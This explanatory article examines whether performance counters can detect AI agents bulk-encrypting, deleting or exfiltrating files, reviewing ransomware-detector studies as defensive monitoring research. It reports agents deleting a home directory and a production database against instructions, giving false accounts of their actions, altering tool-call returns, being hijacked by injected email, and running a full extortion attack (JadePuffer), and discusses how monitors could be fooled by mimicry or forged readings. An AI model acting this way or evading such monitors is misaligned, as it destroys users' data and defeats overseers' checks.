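# Detecting bulk file encryption, deletion and theft by AI agents from a computer's performance counters

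## What the monitor measures and the argument for using it on AI agents

Performance telemetry consists of regular readings of a computer's processor load, memory use, and disk and network traffic. Some ransomware detectors classify a machine's activity from such readings, without opening files or looking at commands. *RAPPER* (2018) describes an early one, which uses event counts kept by the processor. The same readings might also reveal an AI agent that encrypts, deletes or copies out files in bulk.

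If an agent deletes a folder of customer invoices on a Windows machine running Sysmon, Microsoft's system-monitoring tool, the event log can gain an entry for every file. According to Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events*, an entry includes the type of action, the time, the process involved and context such as the file path, so an investigator can name the lost invoices. A disk counter records almost none of this. The Linux kernel documentation's *I/O statistics fields* lists the figures Linux keeps for each disk, including the number of reads and writes completed, the number of sectors (small fixed-size blocks) read and written, and the milliseconds spent reading and writing. Nearly all of them are running totals since the machine started. An investigator can use them to work out how many sectors the disk wrote between 14:02 and 14:03, but not which program wrote them or to which file.

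### Ransomware, agents and tool calls

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's data, making it unreadable without a key, and demands payment for restoring access. *Ransomware Risk Management* (Souppaya, Barker and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds that attackers may also steal the data and demand a second payment for not disclosing it. Copying data out of a system without authorisation is called exfiltration. A ransomware attack reads and writes a lot of data on the disk, and often deletes files too, since ransomware tends to remove the originals to prevent recovery. The guide advises detecting an attack before the ransomware is deployed. A detector that relies on activity readings usually works later, because it needs some activity to measure. *Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive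 Machine Learning* (Aboelmagd, Ahasan and colleagues, 2026) describes the detector's task as identifying and stopping the program before it has encrypted large numbers of files.

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and using other software. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The model emits a structured request, known as a tool call, to do something such as read a file or run a shell command. A surrounding program, the harness, executes the request and returns the result to the model, which then issues the next request. A session can run to hundreds of these rounds. A local agent works on the user's machine with the user's privileges.

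AI agents can do the same kind of damage as ransomware without being malicious. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 207 involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack path. Harmful writes made up 44% of that group, deletions 39% and leaked secrets 17%. Because these percentages cover only what people chose to report, they don't show how often agents do such things. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because the shell reads an unescaped tilde as that directory. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 events, includes the coding agent on the Replit platform that reportedly deleted a live production database in July 2025, during a code freeze and against repeated instructions. It also includes a June 2025 demonstration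 that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot exfiltrate data, which the registry classes as demonstrated rather than realised because nobody documented harm to a customer.

Only some of these events are bulk file operations, meaning the encryption, deletion or copying of many files in one course of action, authorised or not. A leaked password is a few bytes long, so measuring data volume is unlikely to reveal it.

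### Where the readings come from

A hardware performance counter is a register inside the processor that counts low-level events, such as instructions executed or cache misses (when the data the processor needs is not in its fast local memory). Chip makers added these counters to help programmers diagnose slow software, and each processor has only a few. In *Towards Effective Machine Learning Models for Ransomware Detection via Low-Level Hardware Information*, Woralert, Liu and Blasingame (2024) used an AMD processor that can count more than 60 types of event, but only six at once. They chose branches, instructions, data-cache accesses, loads, stores and last-level cache misses, and read the counters every 10 milliseconds.

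System-wide counter readings, like the ones Woralert and colleagues took, give an aggregate view of the processor and cannot tie activity to a particular program. Aboelmagd and colleagues consider this a limitation of the counters, but earlier detectors collected counts for individual programs, which is possible with the operating system's support.

The operating system also keeps usage figures, including the share of time the processor is busy, the memory in use and the disk totals described above. These are coarser than processor events, but they are available by default and need no special hardware. Melaragno and Casey (2022), in *Detecting Ransomware Execution in a Timely Manner*, infected virtual machines with ransomware and collected processor, memory and disk figures of this kind.

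A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a physical one, the host. Software on the host called the hypervisor runs virtual machines and can observe them from outside. *Detection of Ransomware using Immutable Anomalous Performance Data*, by Boppana, Thummapudi and colleagues, describes a set-up in which the virtual machine ran Windows 7 and the host ran Ubuntu Linux. Tools on the host read a handful of processor events and eight disk statistics for the virtual machine: the number of read and write requests, the bytes read and written, the number of flushes (commands to commit pending writes to the disk), and the total time spent on reads, writes and flushes. A monitor is called out-of-band if it collects and analyses its readings outside the reach of the software it watches, though the separation can be more or less complete.

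### Activity counts, metadata and content statistics

Papers on ransomware detection often draw on three kinds of evidence without keeping them apart, and the differences matter for any claim about privacy.

Activity counts measure amounts of work, such as instructions, cache misses, sectors written and bytes sent. They are the only kind of data that can be collected entirely without reading files, commands or messages, and for the same reason they carry little meaning. In *AgentLens*, Hong (2026) recorded tool events, resource usage, kernel events and processor counters side by side for ten agent frameworks, and noted that the processor counters "carry no semantic context".

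File and system-call metadata describes individual operations. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for instance to open or delete a file, and its metadata includes the file's path and the process that made the request. Most established detectors use this kind of data. *Detection of Ransomware Attacks Using Processor and Disk Usage Data* (Thummapudi, Lama and Boppana, 2023) lists processes, system calls and file activities as what current approaches monitor. Metadata usually excludes file contents, but it is not content-blind, because a path such as "redundancies/draft-list.xlsx" is revealing and Sysmon's process-creation event includes the full command line. Collection can also extend to file contents without much notice. *Sysmon v15.15* (Russinovich and Garnier, 2024) describes two events for a deleted file, one that records the deletion and another that also saves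 a copy of the file. A count of delete requests per second, without names or arguments, is a borderline case because it reveals nothing about contents but still requires intercepting the requests.

Content statistics are numbers computed from the data itself. The usual one is Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a block of data uses the 256 possible byte values. If *p*ᵢ is the share of bytes with value *i*, the entropy is

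H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

and it runs from 0 bits per byte, when every byte is the same, to 8, when all values are equally common. Well-encrypted data comes out close to 8, and ordinary text well below that. Compressed files also score high, so the measure does not single out encryption. A monitor that keeps only H keeps very little about the file, but it must read every byte of the block to compute H, and for that reason entropy does not count as fully content-blind.

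A monitor that observes a machine from outside can use metadata, content statistics, activity counts or a mix of them. *ransmap ransomware binary classification*, by the developer mytechnotalent, analyses a ransomware dataset with four features for each memory operation: the address within the virtual machine's memory, the entropy, the size of the content and the type of memory page. Such data can come from a hypervisor, yet they include a content statistic, the entropy. Other detectors combine all three kinds of evidence. Bhatta trains a model on seven features taken from hypervisor logs, including deleted snapshots and the number of shell commands (metadata), high-entropy files (a content statistic) and the volume of data leaving the system (an activity count). A good score for such a model is weak evidence of how well activity counts would work alone.

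### Why anyone would settle for counts

Activity counts leave out a lot, so the case for them is largely that the alternatives require access to more sensitive records. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu et al., 2025) captures the decrypted traffic between an agent and its language model, matches it with system calls, and gives the combined record to a second language model to judge. This requires access to every prompt and response. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) describes a system that logs tool calls at the harness. The paper notes that these logs may contain private user data and that the system can check only what they expose. A company that hosts agents for hospitals or law firms might have no right to collect either kind of record, but it could still read the disk totals of its own machines.

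Performance counts also depend on what a command does, however it is worded. Zhong and colleagues found that harnesses often try to block dangerous commands by matching their text, which fails because there are so many ways to delete a file. For example, blocking the usual delete command doesn't stop a line of Python that does the same thing. A supervisor also can't rely on the agent to report what it did. In 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account of what had happened.

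Zheng and colleagues would object that low-level events mean nothing without the instructions that led to them, since an agent writing an analysis script and a hijacked agent writing malicious code produce similar system calls. This seems right for single actions. Bulk operations suit the monitor better, because their size may show up in the counters even when their purpose does not. But the counters don't show whether an operation was authorised. An agent that encrypts an archive at its user's request may leave the same readings as one that does so on an attacker's instructions, and someone with other information has to tell them apart.

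### Scoring a detector

A detector of this kind divides time into short intervals and labels each with a machine state, such as "normal" or "ransomware running". Four measures describe how often the labels are right. In the invented example below, a monitor has labelled 10,000 one-minute intervals on an agent's machine, and a harmful bulk operation was under way in 100 of them. Legitimate bulk work, such as a nightly backup, counts as harmless.

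| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. The false discovery rate is the share of alarms that are false, here 99 out of 189, or about 52%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here about 48%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, here about 0.62.

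More than half the alarms in the table are false, even with a false positive rate of 1%, because harmless minutes outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. If a laboratory tested the same detector on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless minutes, the true and false positive rates would stay the same, but the false discovery rate would fall to about 1% and the F1 score would rise to 0.94. The false discovery rate and F1 score are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what proportion of the test cases were harmful.

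### The argument in four premises

The proposal to watch AI agents in this way can be set out as an argument:

1. Trace: bulk file operations change the counters.
2. Integrity: the agent cannot alter the readings.
3. Distinctness: the change differs from the changes that legitimate work produces on the same machine.
4. Persistence: it still differs when the agent chooses how to act.

Conclusion: the monitor can raise an alarm in time to limit the loss.

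Trace is the least demanding premise, though it needs checking separately for encryption, deletion and copying, which put different loads on a machine.

Integrity concerns the path from the hardware to whoever judges the readings. *ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a monitor that picks up a computer's radio emissions with an external receiver, explains that logs and monitoring programs on a machine sit inside the same trust boundary as the software they watch, so an intruder with full administrative control can forge or suppress them. Agents have already interfered with records. An investigation by the evaluation group METR into a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, cited by Hua and colleagues, found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

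For Distinctness, Gan and colleagues supply a usable formula. They treat each type of agent task as a probability distribution over the measured signal, and count two tasks as separable when

d(P, Q) > d_drift + d_noise

where P and Q are the two distributions, d is a distance between them, and the right-hand side is the variation that comes from temperature, interference and the like. They do not assume that every pair of tasks meets this condition; it has to be measured. The same reasoning carries over to counters, with P as the readings during a harmful operation and Q as those during a legitimate job. The awkward pairs are easy to guess. *RAPPER* (2020), a later paper under the same title as the 2018 one, names the separation of ransomware from harmless disk encryption as a major difficulty for any ransomware detector.

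Persistence is a stronger premise than Distinctness, which can be true if just the usual ways of deleting or encrypting files in bulk stand out from ordinary work. Persistence requires this of every method that is open to the agent and still serves its purpose. Ordinary malware already gives some reason to doubt this premise, since Woralert and colleagues note that some ransomware pads its activity or mimics harmless programs.

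How many of the premises a monitor needs depends on the agent. An agent that deletes a home directory through a misplaced tilde has no reason to disguise the act or tamper with the readings, so detecting it depends almost entirely on Trace and Distinctness, provided the monitor survives the accident. Much of what Zhong and colleagues collected is of this kind. They list a wrong action by the model as a cause in 130 of their 290 reports, and injected instructions from an attacker in 21. Integrity and Persistence matter in full when an agent, or someone steering it, wants the operation to go unnoticed.

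The conclusion also includes a condition about time that none of the four premises establishes. If an agent destroys *r* files per second and is halted *t* seconds after the first loss, *r* × *t* files are gone. At 200 files per second, a five-second delay means losing 1,000 files. Backups may restore deleted or encrypted files, but they cannot undo exfiltration, so an alarm can protect only the data that has not yet left.

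## How ransomware detectors classify a machine's state from counters

Building a detector that uses performance counters takes six steps. The designers choose which events to count, read the counts at regular intervals, group the readings into time windows, compute a few numerical features from each window, train a classifier on labeled windows, and set a rule for when suspicious windows justify an alarm. A group at the University of Texas at San Antonio followed these steps in the early 2020s, using a Windows 7 virtual machine that it observed from the Linux host.

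### Choosing events and reading them

The processor in these experiments could count only four events of the group's choice at a time, so Boppana and colleagues had to narrow down a list of 18. They scored each event by how far apart its counts were for ransomware and for harmless programs, relative to the spread within each group. They also trained classifiers repeatedly, dropping the least useful event each time. Four events remained:

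- level-1 instruction-cache misses, when the next instruction is not in the processor's fastest memory
- branch misses, when the processor wrongly guesses which way a program will go at a fork
- data-TLB misses, when the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small table for converting a program's memory addresses into physical ones, has no entry for the data the program wants
- instruction-TLB misses, the equivalent for the program's own instructions

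The measuring tool, perf, also counted the instructions executed, for a total of five readings. Ransomware plausibly affects all five because it keeps moving to new files and switching between its encryption code and the operating system's file routines.

The tool took a reading every millisecond for about a minute, giving 60,000 readings of each event per run. A separate script on the host recorded the eight disk statistics. The group also captured network packets, which reveal far more than activity counts do.

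The 22 ransomware samples came from VirusShare, a malware collection, and included well-known families such as LockBit, Maze and Ryuk. The group ran each sample 25 times on an otherwise idle machine and 25 times with a background load of web browsing, video and Microsoft Office documents, for 1,100 runs in all.

The comparison set of 520 harmless runs included three programs that do much the same work as ransomware: a secure-deletion tool, a tool that encrypts and decrypts files with the standard AES cipher, and the 7zip compressor. The rest of the set was dry runs, in which none of the three was active. These programs make the test harder, because a detector compared only against text editors and calculators could have scored well just by recognising a busy machine.

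### From a thousand counts to ten numbers

A classifier works on windows, since a single reading says little. In the main analysis a window held 200 readings, which at one reading per millisecond is 0.2 seconds. Five events over 200 readings make 1,000 counts. For each event the group kept only the mean and the standard deviation:

mean = (1/200) Σ *x*ᵢ

standard deviation = √[(1/200) Σ (*x*ᵢ − mean)²]

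Two figures for each of five events make ten numbers, and the classifier receives nothing else about that fifth of a second.

Keeping the standard deviation as well as the mean lets the classifier tell a uniform computation from a program that alternates between two kinds of work. Suppose every reading in one window is close to 4,000 branch misses, while half the readings in another are 1,000 and half are 7,000. Both windows have a mean of 4,000, but the standard deviation is close to zero in the first and 3,000 in the second.

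These two figures don't preserve the order of the readings, however. A hundred readings of 1,000 followed by a hundred of 7,000 give the same two figures as two hundred readings that alternate between those values. A version of the method from March 2021 kept some of the order by splitting each window into *k* parts and adding measures of how regularly the counts rose and fell. It required 4*k* numbers per event, or 80 in total for five events and four parts. By August 2021 the group had moved to the simpler scheme.

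*Battle for Data Integrity*, a student thesis on memory and storage readings taken at the hypervisor, offers some support for the change. A model that ignores the order of the readings did better on every measure than two kinds of model that use it.

### Training and the two tests

The group's main classifier was a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose results are combined by vote. Each tree is built from a different random portion of the training data and applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether the mean number of data-TLB misses is above a set value. For each analysis, the group randomly drew 500 ransomware runs and 500 harmless ones and used 30,000 readings from each run. These readings made 150 windows per run and 150,000 in total, half of them from ransomware. The group trained the classifier on 80% of the data, tested it on the rest and averaged the results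 of 51 repetitions.

In one test, the classifier trained on 11 of the ransomware samples and was tested on the other 11, which imitates an attack by ransomware that the detector's makers have never seen. The other test used all 22 samples in both training and testing, so it measures only whether the detector can recognise ransomware it was trained on.

The 11-sample test is more informative if the two halves contain different ransomware families, because criminals reuse code. The security company Malwarebytes labels eight of the 22 samples as Sodinokibi, also known as REvil. If both halves had included Sodinokibi, some of the "new" ransomware would have resembled samples in the other half. The group's list for this test places members of a family together, which suggests that the group tried to keep each family in one half.

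Thummapudi and colleagues published the method in *IEEE Access* in 2023. *Ransomware Detection in Healthcare*, a 2025 paper that reviews the method, reports that the detector reached 98% accuracy and responded within 400 milliseconds, or two of the windows described above. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, so it doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms. If half the test windows were harmful, as in the earlier experiments, the false positive rate could be anywhere from 0 to 4%.

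These experiments classified recordings, but a deployed detector has to keep up with a machine as it runs. The group listed such a detector as work in progress in its slides. The host would collect and classify readings, raise an alert and begin to limit the damage, with disk and network data as corroboration. Thummapudi, Boppana and Lama (2024) took up the problem in *Towards Live Detection of Ransomware Attacks*, presented at a conference in London that September.

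### From labels to an alarm

A detector that labels a window every 0.2 seconds produces 432,000 labels a day. If it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless windows, it would produce more than 8,000 false labels a day on an idle office computer. Most designs therefore include a rule that combines several labels or adjusts the confidence a label requires.

The San Antonio group experimented with separate probability thresholds for calling a window harmful and for calling it harmless. It also added a step that first estimates whether the machine is under background load. Aboelmagd and colleagues smooth the classifier's output over time. If *p*ₜ is the estimated probability of ransomware in window *t*, the detector acts on

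*p̂*ₜ = α*p*ₜ + (1 − α)*p̂*ₜ₋₁

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the newest window gets. With a low α, one odd window hardly moves the estimate, but a real attack takes longer to push it over the threshold. The same trade-off applies to any rule that waits for confirmation. Requiring five suspicious windows in a row at 0.2 seconds each means a delay of at least a second.

### Learning what is normal

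A classifier trained on old ransomware may miss new kinds. The 2020 version of *RAPPER* trains its detector only on normal activity to try to avoid this problem. The detector runs a small "watchdog" program and counts that program's instructions, cache references, cache misses, branches and branch misses every 10 milliseconds. These counts change when other software competes with the watchdog for the processor.

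The classifier is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. If *X* is a window of readings, φ the compression and ψ the rebuilding, the reconstruction error is

L = ‖*X* − ψ(φ(*X*))‖²

After training on normal windows, the network reconstructs similar windows well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error indicates unusual activity. The threshold is the average error for normal windows plus three standard deviations. Each window covers one second, and a new one begins every 10 milliseconds.

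Three of the four ransomware programs in the test, Vipasana, Locky and Petya, crossed the threshold in the first window. WannaCry did not cross it until the 432nd window, which ended 5,310 milliseconds after launch (1,000 + 431 × 10). In a sample run, the ransomware encrypted 68 of 10,000 files before the detector stopped it. The files were about 21 bytes long, and the group expected fewer losses with files of ordinary size.

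Harmless programs can also cross the threshold, as the SPEC benchmarks, a standard set of demanding test programs, did in their first window. The group had deliberately left heavy computation out of the training data because a detector trained on it might miss ransomware. To reduce the resulting false alarms, the group added a check for repetition. Ransomware opens, encrypts, closes and deletes one file after another. A Fourier transform reveals this repetition by breaking a series of readings into regular cycles and measuring the strength of each. For most of the events, SPEC's cycles resembled those of normal activity, while WannaCry's were stronger at nearly every frequency. A second autoencoder, trained on transformed readings, flagged all four ransomware programs but not SPEC.

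The detector also flagged TrueCrypt and VeraCrypt, two legitimate disk-encryption programs. To distinguish such programs from ransomware, it compares suspicious programs with a stored pattern of the errors that TrueCrypt produces. VeraCrypt matched this pattern closely, and the ransomware did not. The comparison depends on disk-encryption programs using the same mode of encryption, and it took roughly five more seconds for WannaCry. It also fails when ransomware itself uses disk-encryption software, as Mamba does. In such cases the detector pauses the program and asks the user whether they started it, because even more refined counters could not show this.

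RATAFIA, a related detector that Alam and colleagues presented in 2019, also combined an autoencoder with frequency analysis. Boppana and colleagues note that it was tested on four or five ransomware programs, on machines without background load, and that detection took a second or more. Results from so few programs are weak evidence of how well it would detect ransomware in general.

### Deciding early

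In *RanStop*, Pundir, Tehranipoor and Rahman (2020) tried to identify ransomware before it could do any damage. Their detector reads the counters every 100 microseconds from the moment a program starts, and classifies the program after 20 readings, or 2 milliseconds. It uses a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a neural network designed for sequences. They evaluated it on 80 ransomware programs and 76 harmless ones, a mixture of encryption tools and C programs from GitHub. They averaged each score over 50 random splits into training and test sets, with no program in both sets.

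The researchers tested 16 groups of processor measurements one at a time. The data-TLB group reached 97% accuracy, and most of the others scored between about 75% and 90%. Using only the instruction-TLB group, the classifier labelled every program harmless and scored about 50%. Yet the San Antonio team chose instruction-TLB misses as one of its four events, so the best events may differ between machines or methods.

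The errors were mostly false alarms. With 70% of the programs used for training, the data-TLB version missed about 3% of ransomware and flagged 6.5% of harmless programs, while the version using branch measurements missed about 4% and flagged 40%. Pundir and colleagues attributed this to harmless programs whose processor activity resembles that of ransomware, and expected more training data to help.

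Very short recordings also worked well in *Evaluation of Selected Side-Channel Analysis Methods for Ransomware Classification and Detection* (Hill, 2023), a University of Maryland dissertation. Four of five classifiers exceeded 90% accuracy using four to six processor events, measured for a fraction of a second on a computer without virtual machines. Hill reports that ransomware begins encrypting within two seconds of launch, on average.

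If so, the 2 milliseconds that RanStop measures probably consist mostly of start-up work. The detector would then be recognising a type of program by how it starts, and its 97% would be weak evidence that it can detect bulk file operations. RanStop also does not detect ransomware that waits before it attacks, as Boppana and colleagues point out.

### Waiting for more data

In a 2024 study at Clarkson University, Woralert and colleagues continuously monitored an entire computer, an eight-core AMD machine running Linux. They collected the six processor events and sent the readings to a second computer for classification. The monitored computer held 65 gigabytes of videos, photos, source code and documents. The researchers ran about a dozen ransomware programs on it, one at a time, and restored the system after each. The harmless activity included programming, copying and moving files, web browsing,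 video streaming, stress tests and legitimate encryption.

LightGBM did best on the raw readings among several classifiers compared at four window lengths. It uses gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

| Window | LightGBM accuracy | LSTM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 99.77% | 97.05% |
| 1 second | 99.85% | 97.82% |
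| 5 seconds | 99.93% | 98.03% |
| 10 seconds | 99.97% | 98.50% |

The often-quoted 99.97% therefore requires ten seconds of data. At 200 files per second, an attacker could encrypt 2,000 files in that time, compared with 100 in half a second. The longer window adds a fifth of a percentage point, so the half-second window looks like the better choice for limiting losses.

The researchers also converted the readings into greyscale images and classified them with a convolutional neural network, a type commonly used for pictures. With ten-second windows the network reached 99.98%, but each prediction took 59 milliseconds and the process needed 935 megabytes of memory, compared with 7 milliseconds and 413 megabytes for LightGBM.

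The scores come from ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts, tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine, and averages the results. Unless all the windows from a recording go into the same part, neighbouring windows from a single attack can end up in both the training and test data, so the classifier is tested on data nearly identical to what it was trained on. A score like 99.97% mainly shows that the machine's states were easy to separate under the conditions of the recordings, and does not predict how well the classifier would work on other ransomware or other computers.

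### Usage figures and physical sensors

Ransomware can sometimes be detected without special processor events. In 2022 Melaragno and Casey, at the US Naval Academy, used 134 ordinary figures on processor, memory, disk and network use, collected once or twice a second. These figures cover the whole machine, so the same ransomware produces different totals depending on what else is running. The researchers therefore looked for sudden changes in the ratios between figures.

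Suppose *n* processes are running, and each on average uses *A* units of one resource and *B* of another. A new process then starts, using *r*ₐ and *r*_b. The ratio between the two resources changes from

A / B to (nA + *r*ₐ) / (nB + *r*_b)

If nine processes average 10 disk writes and 5 units of processor time each per second, the overall ratio of writes to processor time is 90/45, or 2. Adding a tenth process that makes 110 writes and uses 5 units of processor time per second raises the ratio to 200/50, or 4. The size and direction of the change depend on the new process, so a classifier can learn which changes are typical of ransomware. This assumes that everything else stays steady at that moment. Melaragno and Casey acknowledge that the assumption is inaccurate, and smooth the data to reduce its effect.

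The classifier was trained on four attacks and tested on 40 recordings with ransomware, including those four, and 36 without. It flagged 38 of the 40 within ten readings, or less than ten seconds, most often after about four seconds. It raised no false alarms, although the harmless recordings included software installation and file compression. A version without smoothing most often reacted after a single reading but caught only 30 of the 40.

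These results are good for such coarse data, but every attack used the same program, GonnaCry, an open-source ransomware for Linux. The researchers also chose the alarm threshold from curves drawn with the test recordings, so 38 out of 40 is probably better than the method would achieve with a threshold fixed in advance.

In *Rapid Ransomware Detection Through Side Channel Exploitation* (2021), Taylor, Larson and Thornton used measurements less directly tied to software, such as temperature, voltage and power, from the sensors built into computers to protect their hardware. They wrote a script that imitates ransomware by searching a computer for personal files, encrypting them and deleting the originals. They tested it on two laptops, reading the sensors once a second.

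A MacBook Air supplied 67 usable sensor values, most from parts other than the processor. In tests with varying background load, the detector on this machine flagged every attack, taking 7.79 seconds on average. An older Hewlett-Packard laptop had only nine usable sensors, eight of them on the processor, and most of the classifiers on it took more than a minute to react.

Taylor and colleagues also tested their detector with a more realistic ratio of harmless to harmful activity than most studies use. Each test lasted an hour and contained one attack at a random time, so harmless seconds far outnumbered harmful ones. A detector can be highly accurate on such data just by predicting that there is no attack. The researchers scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing, and remains meaningful when one class is much larger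 than the other. The average score on the MacBook was 0.89. On the Hewlett-Packard without background load, nearly all the classifiers exceeded 90% accuracy, yet none scored above 0.5 on the coefficient.

Counters can classify a machine's state faster than physical measurements can. Using the current drawn by a solid-state drive, Hill reached 96% accuracy with 15 seconds of data but only 83% with two seconds. Processor counters gave the highest accuracy in the shortest time.

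### Counters as one stage among several

Recent designs combine counters with other evidence. Aboelmagd and colleagues built a detector that first examines a program's file before it runs, looking at features such as its instruction sequences and the system functions it calls. If the program looks suspicious, the detector then monitors it live in half-second windows.

Live monitoring begins with a processor trace, a detailed record of a program's execution that recent Intel chips can produce. If the first window looks harmless, the detector switches to the counters, which have lower overhead. It returns to tracing when the estimated risk is high or rises suddenly, or when the classifier's confidence is low. If the trace confirms an attack, the detector stops the program and restores files from recent backups.

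The researchers tested each data source separately to find out what it contributes. They used ransomware samples that they had altered to make detection harder, for example by inserting pauses or rearranging steps.

| Live monitoring | Accuracy on altered samples | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Counters only | 70.8% | 6.0 seconds |
| Traces only | 89.6% | 2.8 seconds |
| Counters, with traces when needed | 88.3% | 4.2 seconds |

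Adding counters to traces made the detector slightly less accurate and considerably slower, but the combination is easier to run all the time. Reading counters takes 0.6 milliseconds of work per window, while tracing takes 2.9 milliseconds and much more memory. On altered samples, counters alone would have been a poor substitute for traces.

On unaltered samples the complete system averaged 91.9% accuracy, against 83.2% for RATAFIA, which the researchers ran for comparison. Of the 518 programs in the original test set, 385 were ransomware, so labeling every program ransomware would be 74% accurate. Some of the published figures conflict. The paper gives the complete system's average detection time as 2,784 milliseconds in one place and 4,150 in another. It also reports an average F1 score of 0.95 with a precision of 92.5% and a true positive rate of 91.5%, although an F1 score cannot be higher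 than both of the rates it combines. The gap between counters and traces is probably too large for such errors to explain, but small differences between the systems are weak evidence that one is better.

This design is also far from content-blind, since it inspects program files, records execution in detail and logs which files change. Its first stage needs an unfamiliar program to inspect, and an AI agent that deletes files with the operating system's own commands may never provide one.

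### The case for the Trace premise

Together these tests are good evidence that bulk encryption changes a machine's readings. The effect appears in processor events on Intel and AMD chips, in ordinary usage figures, and in temperature and power sensors. Different groups found it with different classifiers, so one laboratory's mistake could not explain all the results. Several groups also included compression or legitimate encryption among the harmless activities.

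The evidence covers known ransomware on the machines the researchers used. Some tests used samples or whole programs held back from training, but these came from the same collection and ran on the same computer. *Battle for Data Integrity* found inconsistent performance against ransomware with unfamiliar behaviour. Almost all the evidence concerns encryption. Ransomware may delete the original files as it encrypts, but none of these studies measured how well a detector recognises harmful deletion without encryption, or the copying of files to another machine.

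The labels pose a further problem for detecting AI agents. The San Antonio group's harmless programs were a secure-deletion tool, an encryption tool and a compressor, all of which an agent could run from a command line. If an agent used them to wipe or lock a company's files, it would produce readings like those the group's classifier had learned to label harmless, so the classifier would mislabel the activity even when working as designed.

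## Encryption, deletion and exfiltration leave different traces

Encrypting a file, deleting it and sending it to another computer take different kinds of work. Suppose a folder holds 10,000 files of one megabyte each, or 10 gigabytes in all. The table shows how much data each operation would move if encryption covered every byte, none of the files were already in memory, and the files were sent uncompressed.

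| Operation | Read from disk | Written to disk | Sent over the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 10 GB | 10 GB | Almost nothing |
| Ordinary deletion | Folder and file records only | About 40 MB | Almost nothing |
| Secure deletion, one overwrite | Folder and file records only | 10 GB | Almost nothing |
| Exfiltration | 10 GB | Almost nothing | 10 GB |

These figures are calculated rather than measured. The 40 megabytes for ordinary deletion assumes that deleting each file changes 4 kilobytes of records, and a real file system may write more or less. Encryption reads and writes 20 gigabytes in total, about 500 times that estimate.

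### Encryption

*Peeler* (2021) describes a ransomware detector based on operating-system events and divides file encryption into four steps. The ransomware opens the file, reads it, writes the encrypted version to memory or to a new file, and then overwrites or deletes the original. The details vary, and *DEFEAT* (2026) identifies 165 distinct patterns of file activity in ransomware. Some programs write to a second file before they read the original, some rename the encrypted file twice, and some delete the original and create it again with encrypted contents.

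This variety probably matters less for a monitor that reads only totals. Encrypting a whole one-megabyte file means reading about a megabyte and writing about as much, whatever the order of the steps, so the disk's read and write counts should both rise. Processor counts should rise too, because every byte has to pass through the processor. The ransomware tests at San Antonio and elsewhere did find changes in processor events during attacks.

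*SHIELD* (2025) reports disk activity from 30 runs of ransomware and 30 of harmless software, with 498,230 read and write requests in total. The ransomware wrote more intensively and touched more files. The number of requests distinguished the two poorly, averaging about 8,700 per ransomware run and 7,900 per harmless run. The paper warns that no single average is enough to identify ransomware, since many of the measurements rise and fall together. *SHIELD* also uses entropy and details of the file system, so its results don't show how well activity counts would work alone.

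The same reservation applies to *Machine Learning-based Ransomware Detection* (2022), which describes a system that observes a disk from a hypervisor. The system measures how widely requests are scattered across the disk, the entropy of what the computer writes, and how fast data moves, but only the speed is a plain activity count. It reached an average F1 score of 96.2% for ransomware and 94.1% for variants.

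Disk readings can also lag behind the damage because operating systems often keep newly written data in memory, sometimes for tens of seconds, before sending it to the disk. Processor counters don't have this delay.

### JadePuffer and the database server

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the security company Sysdig considers the first documented case of a language model running a complete extortion operation. Sysdig named the attacker JadePuffer. The agent ran its commands on an internet-facing server with Langflow, a framework for building applications around language models, but its target was a separate production server with a MySQL database.

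The commands that Sysdig captured show the agent encrypting 1,342 configuration items with a function built into the database. It then deleted the original table and its history, followed by whole databases. It displayed the encryption key once and never stored it, so the victim could not have recovered the items by paying. The agent issued more than 600 separate commands or scripts and once corrected a failed step in 31 seconds. Sysdig based its account of the damage on the captured commands, not on readings from the database server.

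The database server did the encrypting, so only its counters could have shown that work, and even they may have changed only slightly. Configuration items tend to be short texts. If they averaged 10 kilobytes, the whole set came to about 13 megabytes, which a modern disk can write in a fraction of a second. Deleting whole databases probably destroyed far more data, but it may have caused little disk traffic, for the same reason that deleting files causes little.

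The counters on the Langflow server would have been even less useful, because that machine sent short instructions to the database and received short replies. The agent also copied Langflow's own database into local files and then deleted the files, which would have caused some disk activity. But it did this to search for passwords and keys, and the search was not directly connected to the later destruction.

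Established ransomware detectors also have trouble with such attacks. *Hands Off my Database* (2019) explains that detectors that watch for suspicious changes to files do not apply to ransomware aimed at a database on a server. Attackers who wipe a database use no encryption and do not access the file system directly. Activity counts have an advantage here because they cover all of a machine's work, whichever program does it. But if a classifier is trained only on programs that encrypt one file after another, its training data contains no examples of a database encrypting its own tables.

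JadePuffer returned to the same Langflow server with a more conventional tool within three weeks of Sysdig's first report. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes a program for encrypting about 180 file types, including trained AI models and the datasets used to make them. The program cannot send data over a network, and Sysdig saw no evidence of theft.

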